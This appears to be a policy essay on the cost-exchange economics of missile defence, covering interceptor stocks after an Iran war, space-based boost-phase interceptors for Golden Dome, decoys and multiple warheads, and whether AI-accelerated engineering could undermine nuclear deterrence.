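Cheap strikes on missile launchers require control of the air. Once American forces had destroyed Iran's air defenses, they could drop a guided 1,000-pound bomb for less than $100,000 instead of firing a $2.6 million cruise missile with the same payload. Suppose it takes ten such bombs to destroy a launcher that would have fired three more missiles. The bombs would cost less than $1 million, while intercepting the missiles would have cost $33 million to $66 million. Ukraine can't fly bombers over Russian launch sites, and the United States could not fly them over Chinese sites in the first days of a war.

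### Radars

Iran had a similar option, because interceptors need a radar to guide them. A THAAD battery has one AN/TPY-2 radar and six launchers with eight interceptors each. If the radar fails and no other can take over, the battery cannot use its 48 interceptors, which are worth $744 million. A $1 million missile that hits the radar can therefore weaken the defense more than hundreds of missiles that the battery shoots down.

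CSIS warned at the ceasefire that the possible damage or loss of several AN/TPY-2 radars would leave a gap that takes time to fill. The United States has received only 13 of them and has eight THAAD batteries. Small Wars Journal reports that American forces probably took parts of the battery in South Korea to repair broken and destroyed ones in the Middle East. The cost-exchange ratios above exclude the radars because it is unclear how many Iran permanently disabled. Including them would make the ratios worse for the defender.

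Iran's attacks on radars also force the defense to protect them. A battery that has to fire at every weapon near its own radar has fewer interceptors left for cities and bases.

### Ten times the output

If the factories had been making ten times as many interceptors at the same price and kill probability, the American half of PAC-3 output would be 3,250 a year, enough to replace 1,700 in about six months. THAAD production would rise from 96 a year to 960. Together the two lines would cost about $40 billion a year, including what allies buy. That is affordable next to the $95 billion the Pentagon requested for munitions in 2027.

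More interceptors might not have changed the war with Iran much, since the defenders did not run out, but they could have fired more at each missile. If each interceptor had a 0.7 chance of destroying its target and misses were independent, firing four instead of two would cut the number of missiles getting through from about 152 to 14 out of 1,691. The extra 3,400 interceptors would cost $13 billion at the Patriot's price, or about $95 million for each additional missile stopped. That could make sense for missiles headed for a radar or a crowded barracks, but not for all of them.

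Larger stocks would have mattered more elsewhere. The United States could have kept Patriot interceptors in Europe, sent more to Ukraine and held a reserve for the Pacific. It could also have reloaded its THAAD launchers. By CSIS's April count, the 360 THAAD interceptors it owned were too few to fill its eight batteries once.

The cost-exchange ratio would stay well below 1, because each missile would still take the same number of interceptors and larger output should lower their price only somewhat. If both yearly and total output of PAC-3s eventually grew tenfold, the price would fall to $2.3 million at Cox and Gansler's learning rates and $1.2 million at Bemis's. With two shots at a $1 million missile, the ratio would be about 0.2 at the first price and 0.4 at the second. Mass production would keep a rich country from running out of interceptors against a poorer one, but an attacker with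 a similar budget could still buy missiles faster than the defender could buy interceptors.

### Cheaper interceptors

The United States had several cheap weapons against drones when the war began, but too few of them. Raytheon's Coyote and Anduril's Roadrunner are interceptor drones, and the APKWS is a small laser-guided rocket. The Pentagon also had a $35,000 attack drone copied from the Shahed, the LUCAS, but not enough of them to match Iran's salvos. According to CSIS, a budget reconciliation bill provides several billion dollars for low-cost weapons. In October, the Congressional Research Service still listed low-cost alternatives to existing interceptors among the issues Congress might examine.

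Buying more Coyotes would mostly save air-to-air missiles and flying hours, since American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones. CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles except Standard Missiles, and the ships that carry them are generally too far away to help. Cheap interceptors could also save Patriots for the Gulf states, if those states did fire Patriots at drones early in the war. Stopping 100 drones with cheap interceptors instead of one PAC-3 each would save about $390 million and leave 100 more PAC-3s for ballistic missiles.

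## Space-based interceptors and the cost of coverage

The interceptors fired in the Iran war engaged ballistic missiles after the missiles' engines had stopped. Golden Dome, the national missile defense that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. Intercepting missiles from orbit is the hardest case for premise 3, that the defender needs few interceptors per attacking weapon, because at any moment most of the satellites are far from the launch site.

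### Why intercept so early

A missile in its boost phase has a bright plume that sensors can find easily, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one interception can replace many later ones. According to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), a Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, so each boost-phase interception would remove about six.

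The main difficulty is time, because a modern solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes and interceptors on land, ships or aircraft can't reach it that quickly from safe bases. Interceptors in low orbits can pass close enough, but they don't stay over one place.

The interceptor also has to hit before the engines finish burning. The hit breaks the booster but usually leaves the warhead intact, so the warhead lands short of its target and may still explode. David Wright of MIT writes in *Space-based Missile Defense* that stopping the engines of a missile with a range of 10,000 km five seconds early cuts its range to about 7,500 km. A missile from North Korea would have to lose its engines about 12 seconds early to fall short of Alaska.

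### The absentee ratio

The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for each one that is in reach of a launch. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate it with a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. Ignoring the time the interceptor takes to accelerate, a rough version is:

Absentee ratio ≈ 4R² sin L / (v × (T − t))²

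R is the Earth's radius, L is the highest latitude the satellites must cover, and v is the interceptor's speed relative to its satellite. T is how long the missile burns, and t is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. The formula divides the area that the satellites pass over by the area that one interceptor can reach. The area an interceptor can reach grows with the square of its flight time, so halving that time quadruples the number of satellites needed.

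The table uses an interceptor speed of 4 km per second and coverage up to 45 degrees, which includes North Korea and Iran.

| Missile | Burn time | Ratio if fired after 45 seconds | Ratio if fired after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, an older liquid-fuel North Korean missile | 289 seconds | 120 | 96 |
| Typical solid-fuel missile | 180 seconds | 390 | 260 |
| Possible fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 2,400 | 990 |

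Published estimates fall in the same range. The American Physical Society estimated 400 interceptors for a less capable North Korean missile and 1,600 for a more capable one, and Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimated 950, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025).

Firing after 15 seconds would take much faster sensors and almost complete automation. Lair and colleagues point out that it would leave no time for anyone to decide, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch. Firing that early may not work, because the defender doesn't yet know where the missile is going. The interceptor would need more fuel to correct its course, which would make it heavier.

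### Brilliant Pebbles

The US Air Force began studying orbital boost-phase interceptors in 1961. Brilliant Pebbles, which came out of the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1987, originally called for 10,000 of them. Each was a small kill vehicle inside a "life jacket", a satellite that powered and protected it until it was fired. Canavan and Teller argued in 1990 that the system would meet Nitze's condition of being cost-effective at the margin, and proposed a trial constellation of 100 for $1 billion.

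Canavan and Teller's calculation gave the defense 600 seconds to hit the Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile with ten warheads. That included the minutes after burnout when the missile was still releasing its warheads. Using data from a space rocket built from the same stages, Lair and colleagues worked out that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. With a 45-second delay, intercepting before burnout takes about seven times as many satellites as intercepting within 600 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin objected at the time that the Soviets could also build missiles that burned for 100 seconds.

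The program narrowed in the early 1990s to a defense against limited attacks, and the Clinton administration canceled it in 1993. At the time, launching thousands of satellites looked close to impossible. SpaceX now has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, so the question has moved from whether the United States could launch a constellation to what each satellite must weigh and cost.

### What a satellite has to weigh

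In March 2025 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed Brilliant Swarms, a constellation of 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each. It would cost $25 billion to develop and deploy. Wright checked whether satellites that light could work as interceptors.

He assumed a missile that burns for three minutes. Clouds can hide it for the first 30 seconds, and the defense needs another 15 to estimate its path, so it can't sensibly fire an interceptor until 45 seconds after launch. Waiting another 30 seconds to confirm the threat delays firing to 75 seconds. The interceptor must hit at least five seconds before burnout, so it has 130 seconds to reach the missile without the wait and 100 with it.

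The kill vehicle weighs about 30 kg without fuel. Several studies found that it must be able to change its velocity by 2.5 km per second to hit an accelerating target. The fuel and tanks for this bring its weight to about 95 kg, already more than the heaviest satellite Booz Allen described.

The kill vehicle also needs a booster to push it out of its orbit toward the missile. If it must cover a distance d in time t with acceleration a, the booster has to supply a velocity change of:

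ΔV = at × (1 − √(1 − 2d / (at²)))

For a two-stage booster, the mass of the whole interceptor in kilograms, with ΔV in km per second, is then:

M = 95 / (1.1 × e^(−ΔV / 5.5) − 0.1)²

The life jacket adds another 40%. Because of the exponential, a modest increase in reach can multiply the mass.

Booz Allen described 20 orbits with satellites in groups of five, which leaves wide gaps between groups. To cover these gaps, each interceptor must be able to travel about 955 km. It could not do so in 100 seconds even at 15 times the acceleration of gravity, and with 130 seconds available each satellite would weigh nearly 20 metric tons. Wright then spread the same 2,000 satellites evenly along their orbits, which reduces the distance to 510 km. Each satellite would weigh 855 kg if it fires at once and 2,490 kg if it waits 30 seconds, or 11 to 31 times the advertised maximum of 80 kg.

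Lighter satellites would leave gaps. With 240 kg satellites, three times that maximum, the evenly spread constellation would cover less than a quarter of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. An attacker can track the satellites and launch when there is a gap overhead, so the share of missiles stopped could be smaller than the share of sky covered.

### The second missile

In the better layout, only one or two interceptors are within reach over most of the sky, and an attacker can choose a moment when there is only one. To guarantee an interceptor for a second missile fired from the same place at the same time, the defender needs a second layer of roughly 2,000 satellites, so n in the formula for the cost-exchange ratio is about 2,000.

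Suppose an added missile costs $50 million, including its warhead and launcher. The defender breaks even only if each satellite costs $25,000, launch included. The table shows what launch alone would cost.

| Launch price per kg | 855 kg satellite | 2,490 kg satellite |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600, about the current price on a Falcon 9 rocket | $1.4 million | $4 million |
| $500, which CBO expects from new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship | $430,000 | $1.2 million |
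| $100, which Pimpale thinks Starship could reach | $86,000 | $250,000 |

Even if the satellites were free, launch would have to cost $29 per kg for the lighter one and $10 per kg for the heavier one. Automated factories can't fix this, because the problem is the satellites' weight and number.

The result is better for the defense against the slower Hwasong-15. Satellites in groups of five would weigh 780 to 1,030 kg each and cover every launch point five times over. The defense would need 400 satellites per missile, which raises the break-even price to $125,000 per satellite. Launching one at $100 per kg would cost $78,000 to $103,000, leaving $22,000 to $47,000 to build it. But North Korea has since built the Hwasong-18, which uses solid fuel and burns out in less than three minutes.

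Missiles also have to launch close together to count as simultaneous. In the evenly spread layout, the satellites are about 420 km apart and move at roughly 7.7 km per second, so a replacement arrives about every 55 seconds. If a submarine fired one missile a minute, each would face a fresh interceptor. If it fired one every 15 seconds, there would be only one interceptor for about every four missiles.

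### Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale recognizes the salvo problem and proposes to solve it by launching more satellites. He supposes that it might take 10,000 satellites to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place. At 1,000 kg each and $100 per kg, launching 100,000 would cost $10 billion. He guesses that AI and mass production could cut the cost of each interceptor to between $50,000 and $200,000. At $100,000 each, building them would cost another $10 billion. The $20 billion total is a small fraction of annual US defense spending.

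Wright's satellites could weigh less than 1,000 kg in a denser constellation, because each interceptor would have less distance to cover and so need less fuel. At his altitude, and with his requirement to cover everything above 25 degrees latitude, covering every launch point once takes about 306 million / r² satellites, where r is the reach in kilometers. This assumes the designer can choose both the number of orbits and the number of satellites in each. The next table applies his equations to different values of r and, as he does, uses a single-stage booster where ΔV is below 3 km per second. In each range, the low figure is for firing at once and the high one for waiting 30 seconds. The costs use Pimpale's prices, and the ratios assume a $50 million missile.

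| Satellites to cover each point once | Reach | Mass of each | Cost per added missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 554 km | 1,120 to 4,240 kg | $210 million to $520 million | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 391 km | 550 to 1,050 kg | $310 million to $410 million | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 175 km | 260 to 330 kg | $1.3 billion | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 55 km | 190 to 220 kg | $12 billion | 0.004 |

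A denser constellation can use lighter satellites, but the kill vehicle and its life jacket weigh 133 kg even without a booster. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 satellites reduces the mass of each by a third or less. The cheapest way to stop one more missile is therefore to add a sparse layer of fairly heavy satellites rather than a dense layer of light ones.

This helps Pimpale's case. His $20 billion would buy about 50 layers of 2,000 satellites each, enough to fire one interceptor at each of 50 missiles launched together, or three at each of the 16 on a Russian submarine. That might be enough in his scenario, where only a few missiles survive a first strike. But the ratio is at most about a quarter, so a rival that added missiles would spend far less than the United States would to keep up. The satellites last only about five years, so the $20 billion works out to about $4 billion a year.

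The result depends most on Pimpale's $100,000 price. He starts from a 1988 government forecast of $1.6 billion for several thousand Brilliant Pebbles, a weapon that was never built, and converts it to between $0.88 million and $1.47 million each in today's money. Booz Allen's 2025 estimate was around $10 million per satellite, and CBO's average is $22 million, or 220 times Pimpale's price.

### What Golden Dome would cost

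CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system with the abilities Trump's order describes would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including $743 billion for interceptors in orbit. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors so that it can engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each. The design therefore has 780 interceptors in orbit for each missile it can engage at once, and 390 for each shot, which is its absentee ratio.

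At $22 million each, 780 satellites cost $17 billion, for a cost-exchange ratio of 0.003 against a $50 million missile. Because drag pulls the satellites down, the Pentagon would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year, and the layer would cost $74 billion per missile over 20 years. That lowers the ratio to 0.0007, not counting what the attacker pays to maintain its missile. To break even on the first 780 satellites alone, each would have to cost $64,000, a 340-fold cut.

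Cheaper launch has already produced most of the savings it can for space-based interceptors. Studies from 2004 and 2012 priced constellations of 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors at $264 billion to $831 billion, according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). Launch cost around $10,000 per pound and made up at least 40% of those totals. CBO now assumes a launch price about one forty-fifth as high, and launch is less than 5% of the cost of its interceptor layer. Further large savings must come from building the satellites more cheaply, which AI and automated factories could help with. The Atlantic Council argues that advances in manufacturing and AI, along with cheaper launch, have already made a layered defense with interceptors in orbit achievable.

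General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion. He says CBO assumed technology from the early 2000s and a different kind of defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*. Outsiders can't check his claim because the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its design. His figure also covers ten years instead of CBO's 20 and may leave out spending from other budgets. Without the space-based interceptors, CBO's total would fall to $448 billion, still more than twice his.

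Guetlein has not committed to space-based interceptors. He told Congress in April 2026 that if intercepting missiles from space in the boost phase "is not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it", according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. In September he said that the first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, would rely on existing systems to stop a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea. More advanced technology would follow by 2035.

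The Space Force is meanwhile paying companies to compete. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), twelve contractors passed the first round, which tested components on the ground. In the second round, each must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, with flights starting in 2027. Success earns $126 million, and the first company to succeed gets another $40 million, out of a planned $3.2 billion in prizes. These flights will give the first real evidence on weight and price, but reaching a point in space is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile.

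Funding for the wider program is uncertain. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a one-time spending bill and only $398 million through the regular budget. In November, Senate appropriators objected to this split and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget. They also want an independent cost estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming law, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

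### How attackers could respond

Shortening a missile's burn time weakens the defense most. If the missile burns out in 100 seconds and the defender fires after 75, the interceptor has 20 seconds to hit it. At 15 times the acceleration of gravity, the interceptor can travel only 29 km in that time, and the missile is at least 100 km below it, so no number of satellites in those orbits would work. Firing after 45 seconds gives the interceptor 50 seconds and a reach of at most 184 km, so a satellite would have to be almost overhead. American studies in the 1980s concluded that long-range missiles could burn out in less than a minute.

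Fast-burning missiles carry less, and an attacker replacing 300 existing missiles at $50 million each would spend $15 billion. That is about 2% of what CBO's interceptor layer would cost over 20 years, and a country that was going to replace old missiles anyway would pay only the extra cost of the fast-burning design. Russia has reportedly already changed how one missile, the Yars-M, releases its warheads, partly to complicate defenses. Each warhead has its own small engine, so the warheads separate without waiting for a shared stage to aim them one at a time.

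An attacker needs no new technology to launch a salvo. The system CBO analyzed could engage 10 missiles at once, and Lamb and Grego expect that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20. An attacker can also add boosters that carry no warhead, since the defender has to commit its interceptors before it can tell which boosters are armed.

An attacker could also shoot down the satellites, which fly low on predictable paths within reach of short-range missiles launched from the ground. To open a gap in CBO's constellation for ten missiles to pass through, it would have to destroy the 20 or so interceptors in reach, plus those arriving during the next few minutes. If that took 50 ground-launched missiles at an assumed price of $5 million each, the gap would cost $250 million. A $5 million missile would destroy a $22 million satellite. Building the satellites to dodge would probably not help,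 because a small homing weapon can outmaneuver them.

Attacking satellites is more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that retaliates. Pimpale argues that after an American first strike, the rival's surviving submarines and mobile launchers would be scattered, poorly coordinated and mostly without weapons to clear a path through the satellites. But the constellation would have been in orbit for months or years by then, so a rival that feared such a strike could already have put anti-satellite missiles on its mobile launchers.

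## Decoys, multiple warheads and larger arsenals

Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, it can release several warheads and many decoys, and the defense has to deal with each object separately. This makes premise 4, that the attacker cannot restore the ratio cheaply, hard to satisfy for long-range missiles. Premise 5, that the defender's lead lasts long enough to matter, is also hard to satisfy because a rival would see a large new missile defense years before it was ready.

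### Why light decoys work in space

Gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally, and in space there is no air to slow the light ones. A balloon released beside a warhead therefore follows almost the same path at the same speed. If the missile pushes the balloon away at one meter per second, the balloon is only about 1.5 km from the warhead after 25 minutes. The two separate clearly only in the last minute or so, when they enter the atmosphere and the air slows the balloon much more than the warhead.

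*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025) describes two ways an attacker can exploit this. It can make decoys that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, such as balloons of aluminized plastic. Or it can hide the warhead inside a balloon and release other balloons that all look slightly different, so that the defender doesn't know what to look for. The physicist Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, thinks dozens of decoys might accompany each warhead (Lamb 2026, in *Golden Dome*).

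Countries without advanced industries can use decoys too. In 1999 American intelligence agencies judged that new missile powers would have simple balloon decoys by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles, and that Russia and China would probably sell them the technology. North Korea has since shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. If it did this with the last stage of a long-range missile, the debris could look like a warhead on radar.

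### What 44 interceptors can engage

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. They hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. The American Physical Society expects crews to fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. At four per object, 44 interceptors can engage 11 objects.

Each of those objects has a 96% chance of being destroyed if the shots are independent. The 97% success rate that President Trump cited in 2017 came from this kind of calculation, according to Pimpale. But the chance of destroying all 11 is only 63%.

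One missile with a single warhead and ten convincing balloons also presents 11 objects. Stopping it would use up every interceptor, at a cost of $70 million each and $3.1 billion in total. If two such missiles arrived together, the defender could fire only two interceptors at each of the 22 objects, which would give a 64% chance of destroying both warheads.

A single submarine can carry far more warheads than this system could stop. According to Pimpale, a submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, or 80 to 160 warheads when fully loaded. Against 100 warheads and no decoys, the 44 interceptors would destroy about 24 warheads, and about 76 would get through. Firing four interceptors at each warhead would take 400 interceptors, and on average about four warheads would still get through.

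### Multiple warheads and the ABM Treaty

The Pentagon put several warheads on each missile partly because it feared a nationwide Soviet missile defense (Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer, 2021, *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*). In November 1964 the Soviet military paraded the Galosh, an interceptor it was developing to protect Moscow, and some American intelligence analysts believed that an air-defense system near Tallinn could also stop missiles.

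Putting several warheads on each missile was much cheaper than building more missiles, because one rocket and its silo could serve three or more warheads. The defender gets no such saving. If each warhead needs four interceptors, replacing one warhead with three raises the number of interceptors from four to 12.

The Soviet government at first saw no reason to limit defenses, and Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the idea when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. But Soviet designers had already abandoned two plans for defending the whole country, and the new American missiles forced them to redesign the Moscow system. By the time negotiations began in 1969, the designers had largely concluded that a nationwide defense was impossible. McNamara had reached a similar view of a nationwide American defense from the 1964 cost estimates.

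The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The United States opened its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it the following February after Congress refused further funding.

The treaty ended the competition in defenses but did not stop the growth in warheads. A companion agreement froze the number of launchers, so both sides kept putting more warheads on each missile. By 1990 the United States had 8,210 warheads on its long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 9,416. Each side had more than 80 warheads for every interceptor the treaty allowed the other.

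### Telling warheads from decoys

The defender's best reply would be to identify the real warheads and ignore everything else. Better radar is the most advanced approach. In June 2025 the new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a target that imitated an intercontinental missile and passed the data to the interceptor system, which simulated an interception. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, credits the system with stopping a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

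There is little evidence that the defense can defeat better decoys. As of 2021, no flight test of the ground-based system had included complex countermeasures. When testers did use decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the program, replied to the physicists by citing successes under "operationally realistic scenarios", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). But DOT&E also wants more realistic tests, and it reports that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets to imitate them. The first large tests of Golden Dome, in 2026, focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

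Pimpale prefers lasers. A short pulse would vaporize a little of an object's surface, and the vapor would push a light decoy off its path while barely moving a heavy warhead. The physics is sound, and the method takes much less energy than destroying the object. It might work less well on a warhead inside a balloon, because the pulse would hit the balloon. The Missile Defense Agency had a related program to track and identify objects with lasers on drones, but the Pentagon requested no money for it in its 2022 budget.

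In Wilkening's formula, mistaking a warhead for a decoy is a tracking failure, which extra interceptors can't fix. If sensors mistake one warhead in 50 for a decoy, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 30 warheads will go unengaged.

### More kill vehicles on each interceptor

A defender that can't tell warheads from decoys could try to hit them all. Warheads from one missile travel on similar paths, so a single interceptor could carry several kill vehicles and aim each at a different object. Kill vehicles can be much lighter than warheads, because the speed of the collision does the damage. One canceled American program explored kill vehicles of about 10 pounds.

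The Next Generation Interceptor will carry more than one kill vehicle. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 2024, and the Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion on 31 interceptors, including ten for tests, or about $580 million each with development. The Pentagon wanted the first ones in 2028, a schedule that the GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, called optimistic. Trouble with the rocket motor and other parts has since delayed the program by 18 months. Lockheed fired the second-stage motor successfully in August 2026 and now plans to field the interceptor by 2030, according to Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026). If each of the 21 operational interceptors carried eight kill vehicles, the force could send four at each of 42 objects, but four missiles carrying one warhead and ten balloons each would present 44 objects.

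Pimpale expects much larger numbers at much lower prices. Suppose one of his cheap rockets carried ten small kill vehicles at $1 million each. The rocket would cost $2 million and a tenth of a silo $2.1 million, so each kill vehicle would cost $1.4 million to field. The table compares this with the earlier prices, which also include silos. It assumes four shots per object. The attacker's prices are guesses: $50 million for a new missile with one warhead, $5 million for another warhead on an existing missile and $100,000 for a balloon that the defender can't recognize as a decoy.

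| What the defender buys | Cost per shot | Ratio for a new missile | Ratio for an extra warhead | Ratio for an extra balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's interceptor | $91 million | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Pimpale's forecast | $24 million | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| The same, with ten sharing an installation | $5.1 million | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Ten kill vehicles on each of those | $1.4 million | 8.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

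Cheap interceptors could therefore make it cheaper to defend against new single-warhead missiles than to build them. Extra warheads would be near break-even in the last row, and kill vehicles accurate enough to need only two shots would raise their cost-exchange ratio to 1.8. Balloons would still cost the attacker less than a twentieth of what they cost the defender. No plausible fall in price would close that gap, so the case for midcourse defense depends mainly on identifying decoys.

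Pimpale thinks improved interceptors could very probably handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads in total. Even without decoys, if the defense took four independent shots at each warhead, each with an 80% chance of destroying it, there would be a 40% chance that at least one warhead got through.

### Interception during re-entry

The atmosphere slows light balloon decoys more than warheads, so a defender could wait until reentry to tell them apart. The American Sprint missile of the 1960s and 1970s worked this way, intercepting warheads below an altitude of about 37 miles. But by then a warhead is less than a minute from its target, so each battery can protect only a small area.

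THAAD is the closest current equivalent and has a good record against shorter-range missiles. The military has never tested it against an intercontinental warhead, which arrives much faster. The American Physical Society thinks THAAD would need a much faster interceptor with twice the range for that job. The Navy hit an intercontinental-range target with an SM-3 in November 2020, but that missile intercepts above the atmosphere, where balloon decoys still work.

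Small defended areas also let the attacker concentrate its warheads. Suppose an upgraded THAAD could work, and the United States wanted four shots at each of up to ten warheads over each of 50 cities. It would need 2,000 interceptors, which cost $31 billion at today's THAAD price. An attacker could then aim 11 warheads at one city. Because the United States wouldn't know which city, it would need four more interceptors at all 50 to offset the eleventh warhead. Those 200 interceptors would cost $3.1 billion, while the warhead would cost $5 million. If interceptors became 23 times cheaper, as Pimpale forecasts for the ground-based ones, the ratio of attacker cost to defender cost would still be about 0.04.

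### Why defenses can support a first strike

The same interceptors are much more useful to a country that strikes first. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads and the United States can stop 30. If the rival launches them all, 570 get through and the defense has made little difference. If the United States first destroys 95% of the rival's warheads, only 30 remain, and the defense might stop them all.

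Striking first also changes the cost-exchange ratio. If a share s of the rival's warheads survives, the rival has to build 1/s warheads to add one to its retaliation, so the ratio becomes:

R_first strike = R / s

With 5% surviving, the ratio for an extra warhead in the last row of the table rises from 0.9 to about 18, and the ratio for a balloon from 0.02 to about 0.35. These figures leave out the cost of the strike and assume that new warheads are as vulnerable as old ones, though a rival would try to put new ones where they are more likely to survive.

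Baklitskiy and colleagues point out that this gives both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. The country with defenses might hope to limit the damage, while the country without them might fear that if it waits, it will have only a few weapons left to send against those defenses.

Defenses don't need to work well to have this effect. In FAS's *Q&A Session on Recent Developments in U.S. and NATO Missile Defense*, the physicists Yousaf Butt and George Lewis argued that Russian planners would worry about any interceptor fast enough to reach their warheads, even if decoys could beat it. Planners design weapons to last for decades and can't be sure the decoys will work that long. In response to Russia's small defense of Moscow, France improved its warheads and Britain planned to raise the maximum size of its stockpile.

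Supporters of broader defenses see vulnerability itself as the danger. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, argues that the United States urgently needs protection against several kinds of missile attack. Interceptors could also stop an accidental launch or a small North Korean attack. But Russia and China can't tell from the interceptors whether an American president would use them for these purposes or to support a first strike.

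### Whether an AI lead would last long enough

Pimpale writes that earlier arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive, but that a country that can automate its engineering gains more from continuing than its rival does. He expects such a country to build the defenses in three to five years and to answer each new countermeasure faster than the rival can devise the next.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt this (80,000 Hours (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*). They stress that decoys are cheap and that a rival doesn't have to match the leading country's technology, since many effective responses are simple. By their estimate, one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous. A leader would also have to order the launch of hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on a system that nobody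 could test against the real enemy.

Cost is not the strongest decoy-based objection to Pimpale's narrow scenario. If 30 warheads survived with ten balloons each, the defense would face 330 objects, and firing four shots at each would cost about $1.9 billion at $1.4 million per kill vehicle. If the rival spent $2.4 billion to put 40 more balloons beside each of its original 600 warheads, the United States would have to spend another $6.8 billion. That ratio favors the rival, but a country with the American defense budget could pay.

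Confidence in stopping every warhead is a much bigger problem. At today's 55% kill probability, four shots at each of the 30 warheads would give a 28% chance of stopping them all. An 80% kill probability would raise that chance to 95%, leaving a one-in-20 chance that at least one nuclear warhead gets through.

Testing could not show that the defense was much better than this. Ten successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate was above about 74%. Showing that it was above 99% would take 299 successes in a row, which would cost $60 billion to $90 billion at $200 million to $300 million per test. The United States conducted only 20 such tests in 25 years. AI could make tests cheaper and improve simulations, but simulations need realistic data. DOT&E reports that in 2024 the Missile Defense Agency stopped funding a full digital simulation of its system.

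The targets in those tests would also have to resemble the rival's decoys. According to the American Physical Society, a country might have to flight-test decoys that imitate a warhead, which others could observe, but balloons that hide a warhead might need only ground tests, which others couldn't see. Engineers can't respond to a countermeasure they don't know about, however fast they work, so Pimpale's argument depends on good intelligence as well as good AI.

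Secrecy would not help the leader much, because the leader could not hide thousands of interceptors or a constellation in orbit. Pimpale acknowledges this and expects a rival with several years' notice to build more weapons and decoys. He thinks this buildup would work at first, since even a country without advanced AI knows how to make nuclear missiles in bulk.

The kind of weapon the rival adds matters more than the number of warheads. If it added 240 warheads and 5% survived, the leader would face 12 more, plus their decoy balloons, and could offset them with about 530 kill vehicles. Offsetting one more submarine that escaped with 100 warheads would take 4,400 kill vehicles.

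Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could open dangerous gaps before a rival adapts. But the lead in Pimpale's argument would have to last through several years of construction, and American models have recently led Chinese ones by only about seven months. His argument also depends on the first strike destroying almost everything, and interceptors can't make up for a strike that fails to do so.

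### How Russia and China have responded

Russia and China condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025, calling it deeply destabilizing. Most of their new weapons predate it and were a response to American missile defenses in general. After the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia developed a gliding warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and the Sarmat, a large missile with room for many warheads and decoys. The cruise missile and the drone avoid ballistic missile defenses altogether.

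*U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia* (Chin and Mandhana, 2026) reports that China has expanded its arsenal from a little over 200 warheads to around 600 since the start of the decade. That is roughly 60 a year, and at that rate China would add the 240 extra warheads in four years. Golden Dome can't have caused the expansion, which began well before the program, but it gives China another reason to continue.

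Fear of American defenses is probably only part of China's motive for building hundreds of new missile silos. The American Physical Society notes that the silos could be meant to make an American first strike harder, and Baklitskiy and colleagues thought in 2021 that missile defense might partly explain them. If the silos helped more missiles survive a first strike, the United States would also need more interceptors to stop them.

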